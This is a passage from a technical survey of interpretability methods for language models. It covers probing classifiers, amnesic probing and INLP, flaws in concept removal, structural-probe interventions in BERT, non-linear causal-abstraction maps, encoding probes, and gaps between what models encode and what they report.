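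The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of their networks, a bidirectional LSTM that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The largest drop across the four types of network was 2.6 points. The probes could not have memorised individual words, because the words that carried the property differed between the training and test data.

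Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the LSTM instead started with random word vectors and trained on the full collection, its score for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The original word vectors may have encoded tense because it was useful in their own training, so the first experiment doesn't show that networks store useless information. But with random word vectors and only past-tense pairs, the probe still scored 63.1%.

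An artificial task gave clearer evidence. The network had to say whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". A random half of the strings also contained a "c" later on. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors did the task equally well but retained less information about the "c".

These networks predate transformers, but current models also retain details that the task doesn't require. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL-8B whether a picture contained a certain object. Probes of the hidden layers recovered almost every feature of the scene, including the colours of objects that the question didn't mention. A general-purpose model might need such details for a later question, so they aren't necessarily useless to it.

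### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues test for use more directly. They remove a property from the vectors and measure how much worse the model does its task. They first train a linear probe for the property. If the probe relies on a direction $w$ of length 1, they subtract the part of each vector that lies along it:

$$h' = h-(w\cdot h)\,w.$$

Since $w\cdot h'=0$ for every vector, the probe can no longer tell the vectors apart. Another linear probe may still succeed using other directions, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a new one, removes its directions as well, and repeats until a probe does hardly better than always choosing the most common label.

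Any damage to the vectors could harm the model, so the experiment has two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the correct label back to the model and retrains its output layer. If performance then recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop in performance.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT-base, a 2018 model whose vectors have 768 numbers. BERT had to predict each word of a text, including words that appeared in its input, and was 94% accurate before any removal.

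| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

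The result for the 12 parts of speech is the most convincing. Removing them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by 4.5, and giving the tags back restored performance. Probes found phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but removing them slightly improved word prediction. BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels matter too, but the evidence is weaker. To remove the labels, they removed 738 of the vector's 768 directions, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. When they hid each word from BERT, both kinds of removal left the same accuracy, 4.7%. By their own criterion, that result is not evidence that BERT uses the labels.

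Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removing the property (0.09). Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the property at that layer.

The method can also show where a property matters. With words hidden, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Without this information, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a". Removing the tags harmed predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read the tags accurately only in the later layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a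 newer model that processes both text and images. A probe had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, but the causal effect was concentrated at layer 5.

### When a probe removes the wrong feature

Amnesic probing assumes that the probe's directions contain the property and little else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even when a separate coordinate for the property predicts it perfectly.

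Suppose a vector has two numbers, $m$ for a person's profession and $c$ for gender. A classifier predicts profession from the sign of $m$ and ignores $c$. A researcher then trains a gender probe on four examples and removes the probe's direction from the vectors.

| Example | $m$ | $c$ | Gender label | $m+c$ | Vector after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | + | 2 | (0, 0) |
| B | −1 | 3 | + | 2 | (−2, 2) |
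| C | −1 | −1 | − | −2 | (0, 0) |
| D | 1 | −3 | − | −2 | (2, −2) |

The sign of $c$ alone gives the right gender every time, but A and C are only 1 unit from the boundary. The sign of $m+c$ is also always right, and every example is 1.41 units from its boundary. Training that favours a wide margin therefore chooses $m+c$, although $m$ alone predicts gender no better than chance. Removing the $m+c$ direction gives A and C the same vector, so the classifier can no longer distinguish their professions. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender.

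The two controls may miss this mistake. Removing one random direction from a space with hundreds of dimensions would hardly affect the classifier. A retrained classifier that is given the gender label back could also recover the professions, because among examples at (0, 0) the sign of $m$ always matches the gender label.

Kumar and colleagues tested the problem on classifiers that had never used the property, because all their training examples had the same value of it. One classifier used RoBERTa, a 2019 model, to detect contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Repeatedly removing the property reduced the classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used to guide the removal. Parts of speech are strongly correlated with the words BERT predicts, so the same error could have inflated Elazar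 and colleagues' result. Their finding about phrase boundaries is safer, because removing too much would normally make a property look more important.

More precise methods reduce the problem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with mean projection, which removes the directions in which the average vectors of the classes differ, and LEACE, which makes the smallest change that prevents linear prediction of the class. Random removal did more damage than INLP in two of three cases, but never did more damage than mean projection or LEACE. In the example above, the average vectors for the two genders are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so mean projection would remove $c$ and leave $m$ intact. But if profession and gender were correlated across the whole dataset, the averages would also differ in $m$, and mean projection would remove part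 of it.

A probe's direction is also a poor guide to which features a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split a model's vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each vector from a few features at a time. The features most closely aligned with a truth probe were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour. Combining the probe with statistics on when features were active identified more of the influential ones, but confirming their influence still required an intervention.

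### Changing the tree that a structural probe reads

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) replaces one valid analysis of a sentence with another instead of deleting syntax. It uses ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If the missing word is "were", the boy and the dog are both falling, and a typical dependency tree connects "boy" directly to "dog". If it is "was", only the dog is falling, and the path between the two nouns runs through both verbs.

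The method starts from the sentence's vectors $z$ at one layer and a trained structural probe $f$. It then changes the vectors in small steps that reduce the difference between the probe's output and a chosen tree $t$:

$$z \leftarrow z-\eta\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z),t\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_z L$ gives the direction in which the difference $L$ grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The weights of the probe and the network stay fixed. The network's remaining layers then process the changed vectors, and the researchers check whether the prediction has moved towards the word that fits the new tree.

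In BERT-large, choosing the "were" tree with a three-layer distance probe significantly raised the probability of plural verbs when the intervention was at any layer from 6 to 14. The method also worked on sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where an adverb such as "immediately" fits if the vet ran, and a word such as "she" fits if the dog scratched the vet. This second test matters because a change in grammatical number alone might have produced "were" in the first.

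Changes made with the depth probe had no consistent effect, so BERT seems to use something closer to tree distances than to depths. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, even distance probes had little effect. Tucker and colleagues asked this model questions such as who had the telescope in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". The layer at which they intervened affected the answer more than the chosen tree did, although the probes could read syntax from this model equally well. They suggest that the model may not use the syntax the probes detect, but acknowledge the experiment can't prove this.

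The positive result has a similar limit, because the steps may change anything that helps the probe predict the tree, including features that are only correlated with syntax. Bracket sequences allow a cleaner test because their rules are fully known. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on such sequences and found that probes could recover tree depth, tree distance and the most recent bracket still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance. Performance collapsed when attention to the most recent open bracket, which determines what may close next, was blocked. These are different kinds of intervention, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable, but the first shows that a model can work without the depth and distance information that linear probes find.

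### Why interventions do not settle how strong a probe should be

Tucker and colleagues found that distance probes with two or three layers changed BERT's predictions more reliably than linear ones did. They conclude that the usual preference for simple probes may be misleading. INLP removes only information that linear probes can find. After Elazar and colleagues used it to remove the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes of later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, which means that much of the information had survived in another form.

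A stronger probe could guide a more thorough removal, but too thorough a removal would defeat its purpose. As long as a vector identifies a word, an unlimited probe can work out the word's usual part of speech, so hiding the part of speech from it would mean hiding the word too. The researcher therefore has to choose a family of probes, as with usable information.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A possible algorithm first finds the repeated name and then outputs the other one. To test it, a researcher uses a reversible function $\phi$, the alignment map, to split each vector into a part $u$ that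 should encode the repeated name and a remainder $v$:

$$\phi(h(x))=(u(x),v(x)).$$

The researcher then takes $u$ from a second sentence $x'$, in which Mary gives the drink, and inserts it into the first:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(u(x'),v(x)\big).$$

If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change from "Mary" to "John". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges that produce the predicted answer.

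Most studies use linear alignment maps, but the definition also allows non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One is that different inputs give different vectors, which is also behind the result that every layer holds the same information. A powerful enough map can then identify the input from its vector and compute the repeated name itself. The other main assumption is that the network can produce every possible output from some vector, so after the exchange the map can supply a vector that leads to whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

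The experiments are consistent with the proof. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, and also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map therefore provides information about the network even when the accuracy doesn't, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

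Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test meaningful again, but only if the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Causal experiments still give stronger evidence of use than decoding does, because they can show that a specific change to the vectors alters the output. Concluding that the change affected syntax, or any other property, requires an assumption about how the network encodes that property.

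### Predicting the vectors from the properties

*Beyond Decodability*, a paper from May 2026, reverses the usual direction of probing. Its "encoding probe" predicts the network's vector from several properties of the input. The researchers then leave out one property, retrain the probe and measure how much the unexplained share of the vectors' variance rises. Unlike decoding accuracies, these increases can be compared across properties to show how much each one contributes.

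Suppose a vector is $(10a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Probes can recover both with perfect accuracy. But $a$ accounts for about 99% of the variance, so the encoding probe would fail almost completely without $a$ and do almost as well without $b$.

The paper reports a similar contrast in wav2vec 2.0, a speech model from 2020. At their best layers, decoding probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. In the encoding probe, however, speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity at every layer. After the model was trained to identify speakers, the information in its upper layers was almost entirely about the speaker. Decoding probes could still recover speech sounds from those layers well above chance, but leaving sounds out of the encoding probe made almost no difference.

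For BERT, word meaning contributed more than syntax at every layer, but leaving out either one made the prediction worse. Syntax therefore explains something that the static word vectors, used as a proxy for word meaning, do not. Results were similar for RoBERTa and the newer ModernBERT.

Comparisons between properties depend partly on how the researcher describes them, so comparing the same property across models is safer. Each word vector had 100 numbers, while the acoustic description had 25. Reducing the word vectors to 25 numbers cut their contribution in wav2vec 2.0 to about 57% of its original size.

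A property's share of the variance also doesn't show how much the network uses it. In the example, the next layer could multiply $a$ by 0 and $b$ by 1,000. *Beyond Decodability* acknowledges that its method, like ordinary probing, only observes the vectors and can't establish their causal role.

### Emphasis that a model does not report

A model can also fail to report information that a probe finds in it. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) studies which words people stress when reading aloud. It uses audiobook recordings in which software had assigned each word one of three levels of emphasis, based on pitch, loudness and duration. The language model Qwen3.8 27B received only the text.

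| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each word's most common level in the training data | 62.0 |
| Linear probe, word vectors without context | 62.9 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 66.7 |
| Asking the model, no examples | 58.6 |
| Asking the model, 500 examples | 62.0 |

The probe learned from over 116,000 labelled utterances, far more than the 500 in the longest prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reply that training the probe doesn't teach the model anything, and that the fair comparison is with the same probe on context-free vectors. In that comparison, the information that the model's layers add from context raises the probe's score by 3.8 points. The comparison doesn't fully explain why the model's answers scored low, since the model had to infer from the examples what the three levels meant.

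They therefore tested whether the model had merely misplaced the boundaries between levels. Adjusting its probabilities to fit labelled data raised accuracy only from 62.0 to 62.3%. For words that are emphasised in some sentences but not in others, they also measured how well each method ranked the emphasised uses above the rest, with 0.5 as chance. The probe scored 0.69, the model's answers with 500 examples scored 0.63, and the probe of context-free vectors scored 0.52. The model's answers therefore reflect some, but not all, of what it encodes about context.

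Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prefer the explanation that the model describes a plausible way of stressing the sentence, while the labels record how one reader stressed it. Other models given the same question showed a strong tendency of this kind. For example, GPT-4o gave the highest level to the last word of 81% of utterances, compared with 32% in the recordings. They use "represented" to mean only that a trained linear classifier can recover the information, and note that the model may not be able to use it when generating text.

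The gap can be much larger. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examined yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in which the evidence supports an answer that contradicts common sense. A linear probe recovered that answer about 97% of the time, while the model's own answer, computed from the same vector, was right only about half the time.
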